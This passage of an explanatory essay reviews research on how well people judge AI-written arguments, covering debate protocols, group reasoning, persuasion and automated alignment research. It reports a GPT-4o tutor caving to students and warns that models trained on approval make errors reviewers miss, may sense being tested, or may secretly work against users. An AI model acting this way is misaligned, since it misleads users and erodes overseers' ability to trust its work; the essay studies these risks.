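Debate may outperform consultancy mostly because hearing an adviser who is wrong half the time hurts judges' accuracy. A judge who always believes the adviser will score 50%, and so will one who never does. A debate also includes a wrong answer, but the judge can compare the case for it with the case for the right one.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, when the adviser defended the truth, judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84%, well above the 70% they reached after debates. When it defended a falsehood, their accuracy fell from about 61% to 37%. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right more often, they would be as accurate with the adviser as after a debate once it was right about 70% of the time. For someone using a chatbot that gets 90% of such questions right, adding an opponent that always argues the other side might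 do more harm than good.

Michael and colleagues chose this baseline as a worst case of what RLHF could produce if raters rewarded any answer that convinced them. It is a sensible comparison for studying a model that deceives people, but we can learn little from it about an honest model that makes occasional mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, in which the consultant doesn't have to defend a false answer.

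Another baseline, "double consultancy", can test whether it matters that the debaters respond to each other. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses this baseline with models as judges. If debate did no better, its advantage would come from hearing both sides rather than from exposing flaws. The two-turn reading experiment made a similar comparison with human judges, who were right 73% of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72% afterwards. Those judges could look at the story, so rebuttals might matter more when the text is hidden.

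### When both sides have good arguments

None of these experiments asked judges a moral question. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate might work for simple factual disputes and fail for complex moral ones. They had tried an informal game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might say that it is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass should continue above or below that spot, so the liar has to invent something else. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest player reveals it.

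The dilemma about selling your laptop to your uncle has no such pixel to expose a lie, because both sides' statements are true. One side says that you made a promise, and the other says that the extra $100 would be useful. Some questions in the reading experiments were like this too. In their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found that the writer with the right answer had a strong advantage on questions of fact. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and some questions seemed open to debate.

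The judge's own moral views can also make a rebuttal less effective, because a rebuttal has to start from something the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues worry that belief bias could keep a judge from giving up a false belief. A quote or a measurement may overcome this bias in a factual debate, but in a moral debate the opponent may have only another moral claim to offer, which the judge can reject just as easily.

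The experiments assigned debaters opposite answers and, in most cases, made the judge pick one. On a moral question, this format could also make a very weak position look like a serious rival, and it would leave no room for the view that both considerations matter and the choice is close. The original proposal instead lets debaters choose their own answers, so both can defend the same one or argue that nobody can settle the question.

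An opponent could still expose bad reasoning within a moral argument. In the invalid version of the argument about your uncle's laptop, the first premise doesn't rule out other reasons to break a promise. An opponent could point out this gap, and a reader could see it without deciding how much promises matter. Researchers could test whether such replies help by showing people the valid and invalid versions, with and without the reply. A useful reply would make people reject the invalid version more often, but not the valid one.

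## Do discussion, more time or payment help readers find flaws?

Other readers can point out a mistake in a chatbot's answer. On logic puzzles, groups do far better than people working alone, because someone who sees the answer can usually show the others why it is right. Extra time and payment have helped much less. The experiments on discussion, time and payment all used problems and arguments written by people, so applying their results to AI-written arguments is an inference.

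### Groups and the four-card puzzle

The best-known example is the Wason selection task, in which people see the cards E, K, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The correct choice is the E and the 7. Only about 10% of people solve the standard version alone, according to the abstract of *Reasoning as a social competence*. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss it in groups of five or six, 70% to 80% of them solved it.

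One explanation is that "truth wins", meaning that a group adopts the right answer if even one member understands it. If a share p of people can solve a problem alone, the chance that a random group of n people includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of people can solve a puzzle, a group of six would include at least one solver 47% of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups did better than that, so some groups probably worked out the answer together. For example, one member might notice that the 4 can't break the rule and another that the 7 can.

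### Do arguments or confidence persuade the group?

Groups might also do well by following whoever seems most confident, if people with the right answer are usually more confident. This would work poorly for judging a chatbot, which can sound confident about anything. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek found some evidence that groups follow confidence when they had pairs of people solve easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right chose that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

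Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether arguments without signs of confidence still persuade people. They gave people short printed arguments from earlier participants, with no phrases like "it's obvious". In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

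In another problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

| Problem and arguments shown | Wrong at first, changed to the right answer | Right at first, changed to the wrong answer |
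|---|---|---|
| Three maths problems, one opposing argument for each | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Paul and Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Paul and Linda, an argument for each answer | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Paul and Linda, one of five randomly chosen opposing arguments | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

The zeros don't prove that people can recognise a bad argument. Those who were right at first had probably already considered and rejected the tempting answer, so they knew something the others didn't. Jones and colleagues' comparison of people who started out right with those who started out wrong had the same problem.

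A further experiment by Trouche and colleagues provides better evidence. They kept the arguments but changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. This can't be determined, so the argument for "yes" was no longer valid. It had persuaded 42% of people on the original question, but now persuaded only 1 of 26. If changing one's answer counts as accepting the argument, d′ is about 1.6, much higher than Ada's 0.59. The sample was small, though, and the flaw was easy to see because the argument now answered a different question.

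People who were very confident in the wrong answer to the original problem changed their minds about as often as less confident people (42% against 36%). Jones and colleagues similarly found that confidence mainly protected people who were right.

### Face-to-face discussion

Trouche and colleagues then had students solve the original problem alone and discuss it in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63% after discussion. All 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it, including four in which that person was not the most confident member. In five groups, one student convinced others who had all agreed on the wrong answer.

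One group rejected a member's right answer, arguing that widowers and people in civil unions might count as neither married nor unmarried. The researchers excluded this group. Its objection was reasonable, and it shows that discussion can lead people to question premises that a puzzle takes for granted.

Of the 55 students whose groups reached the right answer, 31 could then solve two new problems of the same kind on their own. The answer to the second was "cannot be determined", so students couldn't get both right by always saying yes. The other 24 may have followed their group without fully understanding the argument.

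Learning only that other people disagree seems to help much less. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave two of these problems to 226 students in 12 classes. In six classes, students discussed their answers with their neighbours. In the other six, they could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread through the classes that talked, but little or not at all through the others. In later experiments, people passed arguments on to others, who passed them on again, and the right answer spread without loss. Knowing that a majority held an answer did not help it spread, and the authority of its source made little difference.

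### When nobody can prove the answer

In these puzzles, the person who is right can prove it using only facts and rules that everyone accepts. Laughlin and Ellis described the conditions for this in 1986. The other group members must know enough to recognise a correct solution when they hear it, and the person who found it must be able and willing to explain it and have enough time to do so.

Groups do worse when one of these conditions fails. Trouche and colleagues gave 10-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector makes €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price feels like a loss. Groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it in only 8 of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 for two other problems. The researchers suggest that children could do the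 sum correctly but couldn't explain why €10 was wrong.

Discussion can make answers worse. In a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, children who discussed a difficult problem about speed did worse afterwards. Trouche and colleagues point out that the children had probably never learned the concept they needed, so the more sensible arguments may have supported the wrong answer. Moshman notes in a review that groups can be less rational than their members, depending partly on the group's size and circumstances.

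Some true claims depend on knowledge that only one person has, and others may have no evidence except that person's word. Mercier et al. (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, studied this with a visual task in the United States and Japan. Most people who saw that an expert was good at the task adopted the expert's answer, but only a minority mentioned the expert's skill when they tried to convince someone else. People who only read a description of that skill deferred to the expert less often.

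This suggests that groups will find some kinds of flaws in AI-written arguments more easily than other kinds. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing an invalid step, such as the one in the argument about breaking a promise to your uncle, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five readers will notice it, and that person can show the others the gap. But if only one person in a hundred knows that a statistic is invented, a group of five will include such a person about 5% of the time, and the others would also have to believe that person.

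Readers can also see flaws that aren't there. If each of five readers in a group has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound argument, someone will object in 67% of groups. Discussion then helps readers tell sound arguments from unsound ones only if the group can tell good objections from bad ones. The puzzle experiments don't measure this directly, because participants had to find the right answer, not judge whether an argument was sound.

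Readers who all consulted the same chatbot may also share its mistakes. If five colleagues each got the same false figure from it, they would seem to confirm one another even though they had all relied on one source.

### Moral and political discussion

Groups often become more extreme when their members already lean the same way, an effect called group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The mostly liberal groups in Boulder became more liberal, and the mostly conservative groups in Colorado Springs became more conservative. Differences of opinion within the groups also shrank.

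This can happen even if everyone responds sensibly to the arguments they hear. In a group of liberals, most members will offer arguments for the liberal side, and each person will hear some that are new to them. Someone who treats these as a fair sample of all the arguments will become too confident, like the reader who sees 12 true facts in favour of a rent cap and none against it. Members may become even more overconfident if they count the same argument twice because two people made it.

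A group that shares a moral view may therefore be poor at finding flaws in a chatbot's argument for it. Adding someone who disagrees should help, because that person has more reason to look for an invalid step and can point it out even if the group never settles the moral question.

### Less time and more time

Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) tested how time pressure affects belief bias. People judged syllogisms like the ones about cigarettes, either at their own pace or within 10 seconds. Those with the time limit made fewer logically correct judgments and relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. A reader who skims a chatbot's answer may therefore be more likely to accept a bad argument for something they already believe.

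More time may not help people who already have enough. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) compared fast and slow thinking on several well-known reasoning problems. Rushing people clearly made them less accurate, but there was only weak evidence that encouraging them to think slowly helped. Telling philosophers to reflect also didn't make their judgments of trolley problems more stable.

Reconsidering can help people who know how to check their answer. In a study by Claidière and colleagues, students answered each problem five times over about four minutes before they could talk or look at one another's answers. On the bat-and-ball problem, the odds of a right answer grew by about 40% a minute in the classes that later stayed silent. At that rate, a class that started with 20% of students right would reach about 49% after four minutes. Anyone who can add can discover that 10 cents is wrong, because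 the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

In pilot studies by Trouche and colleagues, only about 5% of people changed their answer to the problem about Paul and Linda while writing down their reasons for it. Checking the reason "We don't know whether Linda is married" reveals no mistake, because it is true. People have to think to consider both the case where she is married and the case where she isn't, and someone else's argument prompted about two in five to do so. The two problems were tested with different participants and procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

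### Paying people to be right

The strongest test of payment is *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke and colleagues, 2023), which tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on tasks that included the four-card puzzle and problems like the bat and ball. For right answers, some students were offered nothing, some the usual amount for such experiments, and some more than a month's income. The largest offer made students spend about 40% longer on their answers but improved their accuracy only slightly or not at all.

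The extra effort shows that the students cared about the money, but many probably spent the time repeating the same mistaken reasoning. Someone who believes the 4 could break the rule about vowels can study the cards for another minute and still turn over the 4.

People may also not know that they need to think harder, and a bonus gives someone who is already sure of an answer little reason to look for another. In Trouche and colleagues' main experiment on Paul and Linda, 35% of those who gave the usual wrong answer chose the highest confidence level, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about".

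Payment can help if people can also tell from it whether they were right. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, replaced group discussion of the four-card puzzle with auctions in which people competed for money. The participants learned as much as people in ordinary discussion groups, and some of what they learned carried over to new problems. The researchers attribute this to participants sharing information and seeing what they earned. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback on answers also made people more selective about an adviser. But the bonus in Recchia and colleagues' first study, which didn't depend on participants' own accuracy, had no significant effect.

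With more time or money, readers can gain knowledge as well as put in more effort. A reader who can't judge a claim about a drug from the text alone could spend an hour looking up the trial or pay a pharmacologist. The benefit would depend on whether they found better information. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had time to research GPT-4's answers and still became more confident in the wrong answers.

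### Teaching people to recognise fallacies

Readers who lack a method for finding flaws could be taught one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built LFTutor, which uses GPT-4o to teach through Socratic questioning. It asks learners to defend an argument and then questions their reasons, rather than only naming the fallacy.

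LFTutor looks in the learner's reply for a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects them. It then explains the flaw, asks for missing evidence, questions the assumption or offers a counterargument. In one example, a learner thinks that a candidate is unfit for office because of the scandals of the candidate's friend. The tutor asks for cases in which the friend's actions harmed the candidate's performance, which draws attention to the assumption that a friend's conduct reflects on the candidate.

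Twenty people discussed excerpts from American presidential debates with two AI tutors, LFTutor and an ordinary version of GPT-4o told to convince them that the text was fallacious. They rated LFTutor more helpful (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5) and less likely to give up its position. In simulated conversations, the ordinary version agreed with the student at some point in about 91% of cases, compared with 12% for LFTutor. Someone who asks a chatbot to find flaws in an argument may therefore get a correct criticism and then talk the chatbot out of it. But GPT-4o is an old model, and LFTutor's overall advantage was much smaller when both tutors used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

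Participants rated the tutors but weren't tested on new examples, so the results don't show whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies. The tutor always argued that the text was fallacious, so learners could conclude that political arguments are usually bad. That would help them reject fallacies but also make them reject sound arguments. The fallacy labels are also open to dispute, since annotators of American political debates agreed only moderately on them.

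LFTutor still needs a test in which people work on new examples alone, like the one Trouche and colleagues gave 10-year-olds. At first, between 7% and 25% of the children solved each of three problems. After an adult explained a problem, 55% to 57% solved a new version of it alone. After a group discussion, 23% to 39% did, and among children whose group had included someone with the right answer, 44% to 63% did. A similar test for fallacies would also have to include sound arguments.

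## How far can human judgment be relied on to check AI arguments?

The likelihood that an argument is sound, given that a reader accepts it, depends partly on the reader's skill and partly on the share of sound arguments among those they read. That share is relevant to several disputes about AI, including whether people are gullible and whether it matters who wrote an argument.

### What a reader's approval is worth

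Ada, the imaginary reader who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, might read 1,000 arguments, 900 of them sound. She accepts 720 sound and 60 unsound arguments, so about 92% of what she accepts is sound. But she could have reached 90% by accepting everything. If only 500 are sound, she accepts 400 sound and 300 unsound arguments, and the share falls to about 57%.

| Sound arguments among all she reads | Sound arguments among those she accepts | Unsound arguments among those she rejects |
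|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 18% |
| 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 10% | 13% | 95% |

When most arguments are sound, Ada's rejections are usually mistakes. When most are unsound, so are most of the arguments she accepts.

The calculation assumes that Ada accepts the same share of sound arguments, and the same share of unsound ones, whatever the mix. She might become warier after being misled often, but only if she found out. It also assumes that the unsound arguments are equally hard to spot in each case. That may not be true of a model whose training rewarded approval, because its remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.

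### Why adding readers can make things worse

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of a large group will almost certainly be right. The reverse holds if each is more likely to be wrong, as Ada is about unsound arguments. If 101 readers like her judge an unsound argument without discussing it, the chance that at least 51 accept it is:

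Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, or about 98%

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers out of 101. The majority would also accept nearly every sound argument. If half of all arguments were sound, only about 51% of the arguments the majority accepted would be sound, compared with 57% of those Ada accepted on her own.

The votes still contain useful information that a simple majority rule doesn't use. If approval required 71 votes instead of 51, the group would approve about 99% of sound arguments and 2% of unsound ones. But this works only if the organisers know roughly how often readers accept each kind of argument, and if every unsound argument has the same 60% chance of convincing each reader.

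Real arguments differ in how convincing they are. Suppose readers accept half of the unsound arguments 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the first half get as many votes as sound arguments, so no voting threshold can separate them. Readers' judgments may also not be independent. Hugo Mercier, who helped develop the argumentative theory of reasoning, points out that people are bad at noticing when two apparently independent sources are really one.

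### Are people gullible?

Mercier (2020) is nevertheless optimistic about human judgment. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders fail. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation* quotes him as saying that people resist new ideas by default, and that changing their minds takes trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

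A person who rejects nearly everything unfamiliar isn't gullible, but will miss many sound arguments. Mercier's view also requires sound arguments to have an advantage over unsound ones. In the experiments with AI advisers, sound arguments had that advantage mainly among people who were already confident of a right answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug may have no prior opinion, and may already trust the chatbot because it was right about easier questions.

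The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford gives another reason for optimism in *Language models are persuasive*. He welcomes the finding that models persuade best with facts and evidence, because that is how people ought to persuade one another. He compares models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years. If models become unreliable, he expects people to trust them less, and in the long run he expects whoever's case best fits the truth to have the advantage.

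He acknowledges that the more persuasive models were less accurate. His prediction about trust depends on people discovering the errors, which participants in those experiments barely noticed. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an adviser that had always been wrong lost influence only when people learned the right answers. General distrust would also reduce the influence of accurate models.

Stafford also suggests that the effects of persuasion might not last, but more recent evidence suggests that some do. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of AI persuasion was much smaller after five to ten months but still detectable. By then, they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

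Attention may be a bigger obstacle for anyone trying to use AI to influence the public. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) points out that researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot. It cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods, but not dramatically so. Attention is much less of an obstacle when people ask a chatbot for advice, because they have already decided to read its answer.

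### Persuasive power and quantity

The philosopher Ari Deller is much more pessimistic. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), Deller expects AI to become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. One reason is that developers can train for persuasion more easily than for truth, because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them but often lack the knowledge to tell whether it is right.

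If a large share of persuasive arguments are bad, then finding an argument persuasive is no longer much evidence that it is good. Discovering this would be what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Deller compares the problem to the failure of a test that identified diamonds by how well they conduct heat. The test worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, another gemstone that passes it. In his view, even a true belief may not count as knowledge if it rests on an AI-written argument that merely seemed convincing.

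McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, agrees about the danger but argues that AI could overwhelm people's vigilance through the number of arguments it produces, without becoming more persuasive. Models are already about as persuasive as people, and at almost no cost they can produce arguments for every side of a question, far more than anyone could properly examine.

Deller's worry, applied to Ada, is that she will accept more than 60% of unsound arguments. McKenna's argument holds even if that figure stays at 60%, provided that unsound arguments make up a larger share of what Ada reads. But an increase in the number of arguments doesn't by itself increase the share that are unsound. If models wrote nine sound arguments for every unsound one, 92% of those Ada accepted would be sound, however many she read.

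McKenna expects many bad arguments because people with opposing views will use models to argue for incompatible conclusions, which can't all be true. He admits that intellectuals do this too, but thinks the problem has stayed manageable because their arguments are scarce. The effort of writing may also have filtered out some bad arguments, since someone who spends a week on an argument has time to notice that it doesn't work. His case is therefore strongest if the increase in arguments leaves people less time for each, because they would then miss more flaws.

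Deller and McKenna also disagree about remedies. Deller proposes regulation and research on making AI truthful. McKenna doubts that regulation can fix what he sees as market domination, and his earlier article, *Sophistry on steroids?*, warns that a few powerful actors could control most of the arguments people use to discuss public issues. But competition law exists to restrain dominant companies, and journals and public consultations could limit the number of AI-written submissions they accept.

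### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

If readers can't check every argument, they might first consider who wrote it. In July 2026, Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reproduced part of a blog post by Eric Schwitzgebel, who had run the experiments on philosophers and trolley problems. He argues that human authorship is "evidence about evidence". A text gives reasons for a view, and expert authorship is some evidence that those reasons deserve attention. He says expert authorship would still be evidence of this even if a model had produced exactly the same words.

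Schwitzgebel also thinks that experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, and that approving a model's text is a poor substitute for writing the text oneself. Someone reading a finished sentence can easily let an approximate word pass without searching for the right one, as a writer would have to.

The obvious objection is that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt imagine a philosopher who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They think a journal should publish it, because journals exist to spread excellent philosophy. They think excellent AI-written papers should be published for the same reason. Schwitzgebel agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but he is concerned with what to read and how far to trust it when time and expertise are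 limited.

Ada's case shows when an argument's source matters. Suppose that 90% of the arguments from one source are sound and 50% of those from another. An argument she accepts has a 92% chance of being sound if it came from the first source and a 57% chance if it came from the second, even if the words are identical. A perfect reader, who accepted every sound argument and no unsound one, could ignore the source. The merits objection is therefore right about arguments that a reader can check completely, but it weakens as the reader has to take more on trust. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* notes that most statements people hear from others are hard to verify independently.

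This reason for preferring human authors would disappear if models became more reliable. One commenter on Daily Nous challenged Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think better than LLMs, and the philosophers in Meng and colleagues' study rated GPT-4.5's answers above the professors'. Another commenter, Dale Miller, argued that authorship hardly matters once a leading journal has accepted a paper, because acceptance is such strong evidence of quality. A third replied that published papers still vary greatly, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than the reviewers have. Leiter Reports (2026) carries a different argument, that philosophy partly expresses the philosopher's outlook and voice. This could be a reason to value human work even if it were no more likely to be sound.

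Eva and colleagues propose that a human sponsor check each AI-written paper and vouch for it, perhaps with a limit of one paper per sponsor a year. The limit would address McKenna's worry about quantity. But the sponsor would be approving a finished text, which is the kind of checking that Schwitzgebel distrusts. Journals also can't easily enforce a ban on AI-written papers, because they have no public method for verifying that a human wrote a paper, as Eli Alshanetsky pointed out in the comments.

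The commenters also disagreed about whether philosophy can learn from mathematics. Matthew Braham cited a report that a mathematician had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed. Mathematicians set about checking it, and Braham asked why philosophers shouldn't do the same. Patrick Lin replied that most philosophical claims can't be checked that way. Braham answered that some can, such as the claim that a position amounts to the one it was meant to avoid.

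### Research that no experiment can check

The same difficulty affects research on AI alignment, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers hope AI will do much of this work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) asks whether people could evaluate the results and divides research into three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
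|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By whether a clear measurement improves | Making a model better at predicting text |
| "Normal science" | By experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Identifying how a future AI might become dangerous |

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not on how much insight it takes to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, people think about a question, argue and reach a view without ever seeing the answer. Long-lasting disagreement in these areas makes him doubt how well people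 can evaluate such work. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science depends on conceptual progress too. Carlsmith agrees, but replies that scientists can still test what their concepts lead to.

He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing such a consistent story. The same story from a superintelligent AI would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI, that evidence may be missing, so the reader has to rely more on the work itself. This applies Schwitzgebel's argument about authorship to safety research.

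Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He thinks AI could first automate the experimental part of alignment research, and researchers could then use those experiments to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. For example, they could train a model only on easy problems and then test it on harder ones that they can still check. The result would be evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for them to check. He also notes that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

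In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful, even about AI that isn't secretly working against its users. They argue that experiments on alignment also depend on judgments that are hard to check. Developers can't safely test a dangerous AI by letting it cause harm, so they must use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal. Carlsmith accepts that this makes safety assessment partly conceptual, but doubts that major conceptual advances are needed to build AI systems as good at alignment research as top human experts.

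Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and models may also make mistakes that no person would. In one of their examples, a model names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the AI under test what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer could easily change the name, but might not think to check it.

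Even correct studies could give false confidence if they share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all would be misleading if it were. Then the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues think shared weaknesses are especially likely when copies of the same model produce the studies, because the copies share training and data.

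Science often recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a false assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

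Carlsmith suggests testing reviewers in advance. Researchers could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the mistakes, and measure whether AI help makes those people better judges. The test would cover only mistakes the researchers had thought of, but reviewers of AI-written alignment research may face mistakes nobody has anticipated.
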